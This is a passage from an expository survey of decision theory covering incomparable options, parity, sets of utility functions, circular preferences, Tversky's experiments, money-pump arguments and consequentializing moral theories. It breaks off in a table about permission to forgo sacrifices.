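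John Broome thinks that "better" is vague in the way that "bald" is. If the salary of the clarinet career rises from almost nothing to millions, law is better at the bottom of the range and music is better at the top. If the careers were incomparable somewhere in the middle, the edges of that zone would presumably be vague, since no $10 raise seems important enough to mark a boundary. Near the upper edge, it would be false that law is better, but not clearly false that music is better. Broome holds that music is then better, because it has an advantage that law lacks. But that would put the salary above the zone rather than at its edge. So a zone of incomparability cannot have vague edges, and Broome concludes that it is vague which career is better throughout the middle range.

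Dorr and colleagues give a counterexample to the principle behind Broome's argument. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is now unclear whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, and it is not clearly false that the statue is heavier. Broome's principle therefore implies that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. But it also implies that the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. The statue would then have to include some of the crown but not all of it, which is absurd. Broome may still be right that the careers are a case of vagueness, but he needs another argument for it.

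Raz accepts the conclusion of the small-improvement argument at face value. On his view, nobody is missing a fact and no word needs sharpening. The careers are simply incomparable. (Raz also thought that someone who would put a price on a friendship misunderstands friendship, but the small-improvement argument doesn't depend on this.)

Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, agrees that neither career is better and that they are not equally good, but denies that this makes them incomparable. She argues that there is a fourth relation, being on a par. In 2002 she supported this with a comparison between Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart was clearly more creative than some hopeless sculptor, so those two are comparable. A series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, could lead from the hopeless one to Michelangelo. Chang thinks that such a small improvement can never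 turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. If neither was more creative and they were not equally creative, they must stand in some other relation.

The argument's weak point is its claim about small improvements. Similar reasoning would show that a man who loses one hair at a time never becomes bald. If "comparable" is vague, we should not trust a long chain of such steps. Raz and Chang disagree about whether a comparison can justify choosing one of the careers. Their dispute doesn't affect the mathematics, because one number can only be larger than, smaller than or equal to another. Parity therefore counts here as a kind of incomparability.

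### Sets of utility functions

If a single utility function gives law and music different numbers, it adds a ranking the person doesn't have. If it gives them the same number, it adds a tie, and the $10 raise then makes music better than law. Economists avoid both mistakes by using a set of utility functions. One option is at least as good as another when every function in the set gives it at least as high a number.

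Suppose the person choosing a career thinks that a point of fulfilment, on some scale, is worth between $10,000 and $30,000 a year, but has no more precise view. Two functions are enough to represent this. Both start with the salary in thousands of dollars, then the first adds 10 for each point of fulfilment and the second adds 30.

| Career | Fulfilment | Salary | First function | Second function |
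|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarinettist | 8 | $60,000 | 140 | 300 |
| Clarinettist with raise | 8 | $60,010 | 140.01 | 300.01 |
| Lawyer | 4 | $150,000 | 190 | 270 |
| Tax clerk | 3 | $60,000 | 90 | 150 |

The raise scores higher than no raise on both functions, and the tax clerk scores lowest on both. But law scores higher than music on the first function and lower on the second, with or without the raise, so the two careers are unranked. The clarinettist's salary would have to rise to $110,000 before music became better, or fall to $30,000 before law did. Adding a function that values fulfilment at $20,000 a point wouldn't change the ranking, because it would be the average of the other two, and a career that scores at least as high as another on both functions also does so on their average.

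The same sets can be interpreted in different ways. *Multiutility representations for incomplete difference preorders* (Pivato 2012) gives two examples. In one, each function measures a different good and nobody can judge how much of one good would make up for another, so the set represents incomparability. In the other, there is only one true utility function, but we measure it with some error, so the set contains every function within the margin of error and represents our ignorance. Someone who agrees with Broome could treat each function as one way of making "better" precise.

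All of these interpretations still have the problem of a sharp boundary between ranked and unranked options. In the table's example, music becomes better than law at exactly $110,000, and at a dollar less the two are unranked. A person who can't name a single exchange rate between fulfilment and money probably can't name an exact highest and lowest rate either.

Özgür Evren and Efe Ok proved in 2011 that any partial ordering has a set of utility functions that represents it. *A topological study for the existence of lower-semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utilities* (Bosi, Estevan and Raventós, 2024) starts from this result. The result has a short proof. For each option z, let one function assign 1 to every option at least as good as z and 0 to all the others. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity every function that assigns 1 to y also assigns 1 to x, so no function assigns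 y a higher number than x. If x is not at least as good as y, the function for y assigns 1 to y and 0 to x. The functions therefore represent the partial ordering.

A set of functions can represent even Debreu's lexical plane, which no single utility function can represent. A function in the set may give two options the same number when one is better, as long as another function in the set gives the better one a higher number. Bosi and colleagues also discuss a stricter kind of set, in which every function must give the better option a higher number, and point out that some partial orderings have no such set. The lexical plane is an example, because it ranks every pair of options, so any function that met the stricter requirement would be an ordinary utility function for it.

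### Gambles without completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern called completeness "very dubious", as McCarthy and colleagues note, and claimed without giving details that a version of their theorem would hold without it. Robert Aumann proved one such version in 1962. If a ranking of gambles over finitely many outcomes satisfies independence and a weak continuity condition, there is a utility function that gives better gambles higher expected utility and equally good gambles the same expected utility. But the function may also rank gambles that the person leaves unranked. In the careers example, the average of the two functions does this. It gives music 220 and law 230, so it wrongly puts law ahead, and a $10,000 raise in music would make them tie. Someone who had only these numbers could not tell which rankings were the person's own.

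In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed how a set of utility functions can represent an ordering of gambles that leaves some pairs unranked. They assumed independence and a continuity condition: if each gamble in one sequence is at least as good as the corresponding gamble in another, and both sequences approach limits, then the first limit is at least as good as the second. For finite sets of outcomes and many infinite ones, a partial ordering of gambles satisfies these conditions if and only if there is a set of utility functions such that one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on every function.

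The Archimedean axiom can fail for such a ranking even when no value has priority over another. A clarinettist earning $110,000 scores 190 and 350, so this career is better than law, which scores 190 and 270, and law is better than being a tax clerk. Adding any chance of becoming a tax clerk to the clarinettist's career lowers the first number below 190, so the resulting gamble is no longer better than law. McCarthy and colleagues report a more general result. If a ranking of gambles satisfies independence, the Archimedean axiom and a limit condition like the one above, then two options that are both comparable with a third must be comparable with each other. Music and law are both comparable with being a tax clerk, so anyone who leaves music and law unranked must give up one of these conditions. When a ranking is complete and satisfies independence, the Archimedean axiom and the limit condition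 are equivalent, which may be why people seldom ask which one they believe.

### The case for comparability

Dorr and colleagues argue that incomparability conflicts with the meaning of words like "better". They defend Comparability, the principle that if two things both have a place on some scale, such as goodness, height or beauty, then one is at least as good, tall or beautiful as the other. They apply it to every comparative in ordinary language. The principle does not imply that a cup of coffee is better than, worse than or as good as a film, because "good" probably means something different in each case.

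Their first argument starts from ordinary inferences. If someone tells you that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, you will conclude that Kyle's is better. But if two papers can be incomparable, the premise could be true and the conclusion false. Papers have several virtues, such as clarity and accuracy, so we would expect some of them to be incomparable, yet the inference sounds perfectly safe.

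A defender of incomparability might say that when we call one thing "not as good" as another, we merely suggest that the two are comparable. Dorr and colleagues reply that other relations don't work this way. If my carburettor isn't part of your computer, nobody infers that your computer is part of my carburettor. The defender might instead say that every use of "better" presupposes comparability, as "Ryan's Ferrari" presupposes that Ryan has a Ferrari. But a teacher can say that even if Taylor's paper is better than Kyle's, Taylor will only get an A minus for the course, and nobody will object that the papers might be incomparable.

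Their second argument uses the principle that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better (Strong Monotonicity). Suppose that a clarinet career is good with a certain $10 raise but not without it, and that some law career is incomparable with both versions. If the law career is good, it is better than the clarinet career without the raise. If it is not good, the clarinet career with the raise is better. Either way, the law career is comparable with one of them. So no career can be incomparable both with something just above the line between good and not good and with something just below it. But the small-improvement argument is as convincing at this line as anywhere else. There are similar lines for "very good", "extremely good" and "one of the best", and speakers can move them to suit the conversation. Dorr and colleagues think that any range of incomparable options would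 have to fit between so many lines that there might be no room for one.

*In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg 2025), a reply in *Noûs*, answers the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility of incomparable values. The sets of functions show one way Strong Monotonicity could fail. Suppose a career is good only if it scores at least 150 on the first function and at least 250 on the second. The law career, with 190 and 270, is good, and the clarinet career, with 140 and 300, is not, but law is not better than music. A weaker principle does hold, that something which isn't good is never at least as good as something which is. A defender of incomparability could say that we find Strong Monotonicity obvious because we confuse it with this weaker principle. But it still sounds odd to say that law is a good career and music isn't, and then deny that law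 is better.

The vagueness reading avoids this oddity. If each function is one way of making "better" precise, then on each of them either one career is better than the other or they tie. "One of these careers is at least as good as the other" is therefore true on every function, although which career makes it true varies. The inference from "this one is not as good" to "the other one is better" is also valid on every function. Dorr and colleagues note that the linguist Ewan Klein developed a theory of adjectives along these lines in 1980, and they think that apparent cases of incomparability are really borderline cases of vague words. The small-improvement argument then fails because its first premise, that neither career is better than the other, is false on both functions, since law is better on the first and music is better on the second.

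This seems the best reading of most disputes about which of two things is better. The linguistic evidence is less convincing as a reply to de Sousa, who was talking about preferences. A person may have formed no preference between music and law, and it is hard to see how a rule about comparatives could give them one. In a companion paper on preferences, Dorr and colleagues derive conclusions from Comparability that they expect to be controversial. They acknowledge that readers who reject those conclusions may treat them as further evidence against Comparability.

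### Choosing when some options are unranked

When there is no risk, the simplest rule is to avoid any option that is worse than another available one. Amartya Sen called this maximising, and distinguished it from optimising, which means choosing an option at least as good as all the others. A person who can't rank a career in music against one in law has no optimal choice between them but may choose either. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* similarly treats it as plausible that rationality requires neither of two options that someone regards as on a par.

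A stricter rule permits only options that are best on some function in the set or on some weighted average of the functions. The two rules can give different results when there are more than two options. Suppose the person could also become a music teacher, with a fulfilment of 6.5 and a salary of $85,000. This career scores 150 and 280, so neither the clarinet career nor law is better than it, and Sen's rule permits it. But on every weighted average of the two functions, either the clarinet career or law scores higher, so the stricter rule excludes teaching. Both rules let someone trade the clarinet career at the higher salary for law, and later trade law for the clarinet career without the raise, which is how money pumps against incomplete preferences work.

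Caspar Hare's puzzle adds risk. A fair coin toss has determined which of two closed boxes contains a contract for the clarinet career and which contains one for the law career. You can't see inside, but you know that the contract in the right-hand box, whichever it is, pays an extra $10 a year.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left-hand box | Clarinet | Law |
| Right-hand box | Law with raise | Clarinet with raise |

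It seems obvious that you should take the right-hand box, since both boxes give you an even chance of each career and only the right-hand one includes the $10. It also has the higher expected utility on both the first function (165.01 against 165) and the second (285.01 against 285). Hare's rule, prospectism, permits a gamble only if it has the highest expected utility on some way of filling the gaps in your preferences. Every way of filling them favours the right-hand box, so prospectism requires you to take it.

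But if the coin landed heads, the right-hand box contains law with a raise, which you don't prefer to the clarinet career. If it landed tails, the box contains the clarinet career with a raise, which you don't prefer to law. Either way, you know you wouldn't prefer the right-hand box if you looked inside both, so it is unclear why you should be required to prefer it now, when you know less.

Hare thinks you should take the bonus, and so do Francis and Gustafsson (2025) in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. They also question whether you may always adopt an attitude that you know you would have with full information. Suppose one ticket pays an extra dollar if a coin lands heads, and another pays it if the coin lands tails. You know that you would not be indifferent between the tickets once you saw the coin, but you should be indifferent now. Similarly, if you can bet on heads,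 bet on tails or not bet, you know that you would prefer one of the bets to not betting if you knew the result, but it may still be irrational to bet.

Francis and Gustafsson show that your preferences run in a circle if a possible result of the coin toss counts for nothing whenever you don't prefer either outcome. That principle might be used to defend indifference between the boxes, on the grounds that only outcomes matter. Suppose A+ is better than A, and B is incomparable with both. Three gambles depend on the same draw from three equally likely tickets.

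| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A+ | B | A |
| Second | A | A+ | B |
| Third | B | A | A+ |

The first gamble has a better outcome than the second on ticket 1, and their outcomes on the other two tickets are incomparable. If we ignore incomparable outcomes, the first gamble is better overall. By the same reasoning, the second is better than the third because of ticket 2, and the third is better than the first because of ticket 3. Yet all three gambles offer the same chances of A+, A and B.

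Francis and Gustafsson suggest looking instead at the reasons for preferring each outcome. The two boxes offer the same chances of a fulfilling career, and the right-hand box offers more money on average. You care about fulfilment and money, and nothing you care about favours the left-hand box. They also argue for the right-hand box from transitivity and the Sure-Thing Principle, which lets us ignore any result of the toss that gives the same outcome on both gambles.

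This approach implies that one gamble can be better than another even if none of its outcomes is better than any of the other's. Suppose a job offers you a choice between a guaranteed package of $160,000 with 35 days' holiday and a coin toss that gives you either $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. You may be unable to rank the guaranteed package against either outcome of the toss. But the toss averages only $150,000 and 30 days, so you should prefer the guaranteed package if an extra dollar or an extra day is worth the same to you however many you already have. You can reach this conclusion without deciding how many dollars a day's holiday is worth.

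## Preferences that run in circles or depend on the menu

Someone who cannot rank music against law still has a partial ordering, and a set of utility functions can represent it. Nothing of the kind can represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The values would have to satisfy

v(A) > v(B) > v(C) > v(A),

which makes v(A) larger than itself.

The same goes for any other transitively ordered values, such as vectors or surreal numbers. Sets of utility functions can't represent a cycle either. If A scores at least as high as B on every function, B as high as C, and C as high as A, then all three score the same on every function, so the set represents a tie.

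### Tversky's gambles

A sensible rule of thumb can produce circular preferences. Suppose an employer cares more about intelligence than experience, but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' scores differ by three points or less, the employer therefore ignores the difference and picks the more experienced one. Three applicants score 120, 123 and 126, and have six, four and two years of experience. The first beats the second on experience, and the second beats the third the same way. But the third beats the first, because six points is too large a difference to ignore.

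Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, used the same idea to design five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble appeared on a card that showed the prize as a number and the chance of winning as the black part of a disc. This made it easy to compare prizes but hard to see a difference of 1/24 between chances. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize, and between a and e by the chance of winning. He tried the gambles on 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who tended to choose this way. Each of the eight then chose between every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions.

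Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if the person chose it more than half the time. By this standard, six of the eight participants had circular preferences, and in five cases the result was statistically significant. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. In a second experiment, where participants chose between college applicants, none realised that their choices were intransitive. When one participant was shown the record of these choices, they put the intransitivity down to a mistake, but they called the rule behind the choices reasonable once Tversky had explained it.

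Because of the selection, the experiment cannot show how common circles are, and Tversky did not claim it could. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, doubt that it found any. They imagine a student who three times a week offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. Two times out of three she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. But she always picks the place nearer to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building each day. Her ranking is transitive every time, and the circle appears only when the student adds up her choices.

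Changing rankings can explain only some patterns of choice. If someone prefers A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, both preferences hold together at least 80% of the time, and on those occasions a transitive ranking puts A above C. For Tversky's first participant, the choices between neighbours went the other way 25%, 15%, 20% and 15% of the time, a total of 75%. By the same reasoning, someone with these figures whose rankings were always transitive would have to choose a over e at least 25% of the time. The participant did so 15% of the time, or three times out of 20 instead of five, which could easily be chance. Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the limits of this kind together and found a significant violation in only one of the eight participants.

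They also repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not preselected, using Tversky's gambles at modern prices and two new sets of gambles. Two of the 54 sets of results violated the limits significantly, and both came from the same student.

This is good evidence that Tversky's data do not establish circular preferences, but it does not show that the preferences are transitive. The adviser's two times out of three would also fit someone who goes round the circle a third of the time and otherwise picks at random. The method also assumes that people draw a new ranking for each choice. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts this assumption with another approach. Other gambles may be more likely to produce circular preferences, for example three lotteries that each have three equally likely prizes.

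| Lottery | Possible prizes |
|---|---|
| First | $2, $4, $9 |
| Second | $1, $6, $8 |
| Third | $3, $5, $7 |

All three pay $5 on average. If we draw a prize from each, the first lottery beats the second in five of the nine possible combinations, the second beats the third in five, and the third beats the first in five. Anyone who prefers the lottery that is more likely to pay more will have preferences that run in a circle. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around this paradox and report that a circle can be the most common pattern of preference, even after allowing for transitive explanations.

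### Circles that people defend

Tversky's participants thought preferences should be transitive, but some philosophers have described circular preferences that seem reasonable even on reflection. In 1990 Warren Quinn imagined a person wearing a device that passes an electric current through the body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week this self-torturer may turn it up by one setting in return for $10,000, but can never turn it down. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so each step seems worth taking. But at setting 1,000 the pain is so bad that the self-torturer would gladly return all $10 million to be back at 0.

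If each setting has a fixed amount of badness and these amounts add up, then some single step must do more than $10,000 worth of harm for the pain at 1,000 to outweigh $10 million. But someone with circular preferences denies that badness works this way. A better reply is that neighbouring settings can be distinguished by comparing each with a third. Settings 500 and 501 may feel the same, yet only 501 may feel worse than setting 490. Gustafsson makes this point in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), using cups of coffee with one, two and three lumps of sugar. This shows that a step can make a noticeable difference, but not whether the difference is worth $10,000. Quinn advised choosing a reasonable setting in advance and stopping there, even though the next step will still look worth taking.

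Temkin, who rejects the transitivity of "better than" in the spectrum argument, thinks different considerations can matter in different comparisons. He applies this to Derek Parfit's puzzle about three possible populations. The welfare levels used here are illustrative.

| Population | Welfare of the first billion | Welfare of the second billion |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | They never exist |
| Mixed | 100 | 40 |
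| Equal | 80 | 80 |

Mixed doesn't seem worse than Small, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living. Equal seems better than Mixed, because it has more welfare in total and no inequality. Yet many people think Small is better than Equal. If "better than" is transitive, Small must then be better than Mixed, which contradicts the first judgement. Temkin suggests that the inequality in Mixed counts against it when we compare it with Equal, where the same people exist, but not when we compare it with Small, where the worse-off people would not exist. If so, no single number can measure how bad the inequality in Mixed is.

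The employer's rule also ignores a consideration in some comparisons, but only for convenience, since a slightly cleverer applicant is still cleverer. Temkin thinks that in some comparisons the consideration has no weight at all. Broome replies that transitivity is part of the meaning of any comparative, including "taller than" and "better than". If he is right, Temkin cannot describe his view by saying that "better than" is intransitive. But Temkin could still say that we have more reason to choose Small than Equal, more reason to choose Equal than Mixed, and no less reason to choose Mixed than Small, because the meaning of comparatives doesn't settle whether we have those reasons.

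### The dean and the three contracts

The usual argument against circular preferences is that they can turn a person into a money pump. In Gustafsson's example, it is 1955 and you have a contract for a full professorship at $5,000 a year. You prefer this to an associate professorship at $5,500, because the higher rank matters more to you than $500. For the same reason, you prefer the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But $1,000 is too much to give up for rank, so you prefer the assistant professorship to the full professorship.

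You pay the dean $20 to exchange the full professorship for the assistant professorship, another $20 to exchange that for the associate professorship, and a third $20 to get the full professorship back. You now have the contract you started with and $60 less, and the dean can offer you the same trades again.

This version works only if you never look ahead. Suppose you know that the dean will make exactly these three offers. You would accept the third, so accepting the second would leave you with the full professorship, minus $60. You would rather keep the assistant professorship, minus $20, so you accept the first offer and refuse the second. You have then paid $20 for a job you prefer to your original one.

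*Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) describes a pump that works even on people who look ahead. Its weakness is that reasoning backwards assumes you would still choose rationally, and trust yourself to do so, after making an irrational choice. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) presents a simpler pump meant to remove this weakness, in which the dean begins by asking for money to leave you alone.

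| Offer | If you accept | What you expect if you refuse |
|---|---|---|
| First | Full professorship, minus $20 | Associate professorship |
| Second | Associate professorship | Assistant professorship |
| Third | Assistant professorship | Full professorship |

The offers end once you accept one. Reasoning backward from the third offer, you see that you would accept it, because you prefer the assistant professorship to the full one. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave you with the assistant professorship, so you would accept the second and take the associate professorship instead. Refusing the first would then leave you with the associate professorship, and you would rather pay $20 to keep your original contract. So you pay, even though you could have kept the contract for nothing by refusing all three offers. If small payments never change your preferences, the dean can lengthen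 the sequence and take more than $1 million.

The argument also assumes that you will give up something to get what you prefer. Gustafsson thinks that any strict preference has some margin, so you would accept some loss, however small, to satisfy it. One commenter in *Against utility functions*, a LessWrong discussion, argues that money pumps should worry a betting office but not people who care about many things besides money. This is a fair objection to the dean's story, but not to the general argument, because you could give up time, comfort or anything else you value.

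But the payment must make the outcome worse without adding anything you want. Another commenter in that discussion imagines someone who pays to exchange an apple for an orange and back again because they enjoy annoying the trader, so they are paying for entertainment. Someone who wants an orange after eating an apple, and an apple after eating an orange, doesn't have circular preferences either, because they want variety. To tell whether preferences are circular, we have to describe everything the person cares about, including how they reached each outcome.

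You could also resolve to refuse every offer and stick to it. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, another online post, objects that Gustafsson's agents ignore their own past choices. Gustafsson replies that if the dean reaches the third offer, you will prefer the assistant professorship, all things considered, and it would be irrational to choose against that preference. If your resolution has changed that preference, you avoid the money pump because your preferences no longer run in a circle. Gustafsson's reply is harder to accept in the self-torturer's case, where keeping to a plan seems the only sensible thing to do. Rabinowicz grants that a resolute person cannot be exploited, but denies that rationality requires being resolute.

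Gustafsson thinks that whether your preferences are rational cannot depend on your luck in avoiding such a dean, and he does not claim that you are likely to meet one. This makes the pump a strong argument against circular *preferences*, at least for people who judge each choice by the outcomes still available. It is a weaker argument against Temkin, because if moral reasons really run in a circle, losing money to the dean may simply be a result of following the reasons that exist.

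### Pumps against the other axioms

Gustafsson uses similar pumps to defend independence. Someone with Allais's preferences who holds the risky lottery in the second choice may avoid free information, because acting on it would in effect leave them with the safe lottery. Suppose an exploiter promises to offer them a certain million in exchange for the lottery if the winning ticket is among the first eleven, but will withdraw the promise now for $100. If this person would accept the exchange, and prefers the risky lottery to the safe one even after paying $100, they will pay to keep a lottery they already had.

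For the Archimedean axiom, he finds only something close to a money pump. The official who puts deaths before money will pay a fixed sum to remove any risk of death, however small. But the official gets a real reduction in risk for the money, so someone who thinks that lives have absolute priority will not regard this as exploitation.

Gustafsson's argument for completeness is more ambitious. Suppose you have a contract for the clarinet career and cannot rank it against law, and a charge of $10 or $20 would not change that. You may trade music for law and then law for music minus $10, but you don't have to make the second trade, so an exploiter cannot count on it. You could also avoid the risk by refusing any first step that might lead to a worse version of what you have and cannot lead to anything better. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires this precaution, then constructs a sequence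 of four offers in which following it works against you. Again, accepting any offer ends the sequence.

| Offer | If you accept | What may happen if you refuse |
|---|---|---|
| First | Music, minus $10 | Music minus $20, or law |
| Second | Music, minus $20 | Law |
| Third | Law | Law minus $10, or music |
| Fourth | Law, minus $10 | Music |

At the fourth offer, you might choose either option. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave you with law minus $10 and could not get you anything you prefer to law, so you would take law. At the second offer, you might choose music minus $20 or go on to get law. The same caution means you must accept the first offer and pay $10, although you could have kept music for free by refusing every offer.

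The argument is weakest where it requires precaution. Suppose you know that you always keep what you have unless you prefer the alternative. Then you can expect to refuse all four offers and lose nothing. Gustafsson admits that it may seem puzzling to require precaution from someone who is certain what they will choose. He answers that only your preferences between the remaining options should guide you at each offer, so a tie-breaking habit cannot make the later choice irrational. But your defence requires only that you know you won't accept the fourth offer, even if accepting it wouldn't be irrational. People with gaps in their preferences therefore have a much better defence than people whose preferences run in a circle.

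### The last apple

Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who will take an apple if there are several others in the bowl, but will take nothing if that apple is the only one left. If the options are described only as "this apple" and "nothing", a utility function must give "nothing" the higher number when the apple is the last one, but not when there are others. The guest's preferences depend on the menu, which is the set of options available, but they do not run in a circle.

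A menu can also matter because you learn something from it. In another of Sen's examples, an acquaintance invites you to tea and you accept. If the acquaintance had offered you tea or cocaine, you might have gone home. The second offer changes what you expect from the visit, so tea becomes a different gamble, and an ordering of gambles can represent both choices. The polite guest, by contrast, learns nothing new from the menu about how the apple will taste.

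Joe Horton's all-or-nothing problem, from 2017, concerns permission instead of preference. A building is about to collapse on two children. You can save one or both, but either rescue will crush your arms. If you could save only one child, saving that child and doing nothing would both be permissible, because the sacrifice is so large. But when you can save both with the same sacrifice, saving only one seems wrong, while doing nothing still seems permissible.

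A partial ordering can produce these verdicts if saving both is better than saving one, doing nothing is unranked against either, and you may choose any option unless a better one is available. Adding the option of saving both then rules out saving one. But saving one child seems morally better than saving none, so if we rank the acts by how good they are, the best and the worst are permissible and the middle one is forbidden. Someone who will not save both children should apparently let both die. Horton's solution is that doing nothing is permissible only if you are unwilling to make the sacrifice, so if you are willing to lose your arms to save one child, you ought to save both.

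### How finely can we describe an outcome?

We can easily find a utility function for the polite guest if we distinguish "taking one apple of several" from "taking the last apple". We can give the first a utility of 2, having nothing 1, and taking the last apple 0. The guest would probably describe the choice in these terms anyway, since they leave the last apple because taking it would be rude.

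But the same method can remove any circle. Suppose the professor distinguishes each job according to the job it was chosen over.

| Choice | Outcome with utility 1 | Outcome with utility 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Full or associate | Full, having refused associate | Associate, having refused full |
| Associate or assistant | Associate, having refused assistant | Assistant, having refused associate |
| Assistant or full | Assistant, having refused full | Full, having refused assistant |

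There are now six outcomes instead of three, and the preferences no longer run in a circle. In general, we can include the whole menu in the description of each outcome, then assign a utility of 1 to whatever the person chooses and 0 to everything else. No outcome appears on two menus, so no two choices can conflict. Everyone then maximises utility, including someone who takes an apple only when the bowl contains an odd number of them. Being free to describe outcomes this way also makes it easy to recast moral theories as rankings of outcomes.

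Broome answers that we may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In his example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he chooses mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. Maurice might say that staying at home is a different outcome when the alternative is mountaineering, but Broome accepts this only if the difference justifies a preference.

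Gustafsson, who adopts a similar rule, thinks Maurice may care about cowardice but not about which alternative he has turned down. If so, Maurice can rank staying at home without cowardice first, then Rome, then mountaineering, and staying at home out of cowardice last. Given this ordering, if he could stay at home for a reason unrelated to fear, such as caring for a sick friend, he would have to prefer that to mountaineering, other things being equal. If he still preferred the mountains, his preferences would run in a circle that his concern about cowardice could not explain. Under the rule, the professor also cannot avoid the dean's pump by claiming to mind paying for a contract only when it could have been free.

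Broome's limit conflicts with a view often associated with David Hume, that a set of preferences can be irrational because it is inconsistent, but reason does not determine what anyone should prefer. Broome points out that someone who holds this view cannot rule out any redescription, so any preferences can be made to satisfy transitivity. For transitivity to rule anything out, we must already be able to say that some differences, such as an odd number of apples, are not worth caring about.

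People who disagree about what matters will therefore disagree about who violates transitivity. Temkin can claim that the inequality in Mixed is worse when Equal is the alternative, and that "Mixed instead of Equal" and "Mixed instead of Small" are therefore different outcomes. If that difference can justify a preference, Broome's rule lets him restore an ordering, although one that no longer ranks populations independently of the alternatives. If it can't, the preferences remain circular. We can't use transitivity to decide whether the difference justifies a preference, because we have to decide what matters about inequality before we can apply transitivity.

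## Whether every moral theory can be written as a ranking of outcomes

Redescribing outcomes can turn circular preferences into an ordering, and many philosophers use the same method to turn duties into a ranking of outcomes. Suppose a judge can prevent a riot only by convicting an innocent man. Consequentialism holds that an act is right exactly when its outcome is best, so it is false if convicting him would have the best outcome but would still be wrong. But a consequentialist can reply that the injustice is part of the outcome and makes it worse, so convicting him does not have the best outcome. Brown (2011) remarks in *Consequentialize This* that arguing with someone who replies like this is frustrating, because the reply seems to work against any objection.

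Consequentializing a moral theory means restating it as an instruction to bring about the highest-ranked outcome, without changing its verdicts on acts. If this is always possible, every moral view is a ranking of outcomes, and consequentialism doesn't exclude any of them.

### Writing a promise into the outcome

The usual method for writing a moral theory as a ranking of outcomes comes from Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, and Brown quotes it. We take whatever the theory counts against an act and include it in the act's outcome. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. An outcome must then include everything that would be true if someone performed the act, not only what the act causes afterwards.

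Suppose Abe has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. He could break it to work at a food bank, which would produce slightly more happiness, or to drive an injured stranger to hospital. The last column subtracts 5 for a broken promise.

| Abe's Saturday | Happiness | Promises broken | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps his friend | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Works at the food bank | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| Drives the stranger to hospital | 500 | 1 | 495 |

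A utilitarian who counts only happiness would prefer the food bank to the friend. The penalty for breaking a promise reverses this preference, but Abe should still break his promise if he comes across the stranger at the roadside. Dreier's recipe doesn't set the size of the penalty. If the duty to keep promises is absolute, it has lexical priority over happiness, so Abe must leave the stranger there. He must also decide how to treat small risks of breaking an absolute duty.

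### Breaking one promise to prevent two

The simple recipe fails in a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*. If Abe keeps his promise, Bert and Carl will each break one of theirs, and Abe can prevent this only by breaking his own. Most people think he should keep it. But if each broken promise has a penalty of w, the total is w if Abe breaks his promise and 2w if he keeps it, so no choice of w gives that answer. Lexical priority doesn't help either, because one broken promise is still fewer than two. Robert Nozick had made the same point about rights by distinguishing a requirement to minimise violations from a rule that forbids each of us to commit them.

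Amartya Sen and Douglas Portmore solve this by letting the ranking of outcomes depend on who is ranking them. In the following table, each person subtracts 15 for a promise they break themselves and 5 for a promise someone else breaks.

| Outcome | Abe's ranking | Bert's ranking | A bystander's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abe breaks his promise, Bert and Carl keep theirs | −15 | −5 | −5 |
| Abe keeps his promise, Bert and Carl break theirs | −10 | −20 | −10 |

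Abe now ranks keeping his promise above breaking it, although the bystander would rather he broke it. With these numbers, Abe would have to break his promise if that prevented four other people from breaking theirs. Someone who thinks Abe should keep it no matter how many others would break theirs can give Abe's own promises lexical priority over everyone else's.

Abe might also think it wrong to break a promise today to stop himself from breaking two next week. All three promises are his, so the ranking must depend on when a promise is broken as well as who breaks it. S. Andrew Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* gives the example of a duty not to lie even to prevent many future lies. The recast theory must treat a lie now as many times worse than the same person's later lies, which is hard to believe as a claim about how bad lies are.

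### Permission to do less than the best

Under a single ranking of outcomes, even one that differs from person to person, each person must choose an outcome at the top. But according to common sense, people are often free to make a sacrifice or not. You may take your last aspirin for your own severe headache or give it to a stranger with a mild one. You may also take two painkiller tablets that you need yourself, even if two strangers in equal pain need only one each. The numbers in the table are illustrative amounts of pain relief.

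| Choice | Total relief | Relief for others | Total with your relief counted ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the aspirin | 10 | 0 | 100 |
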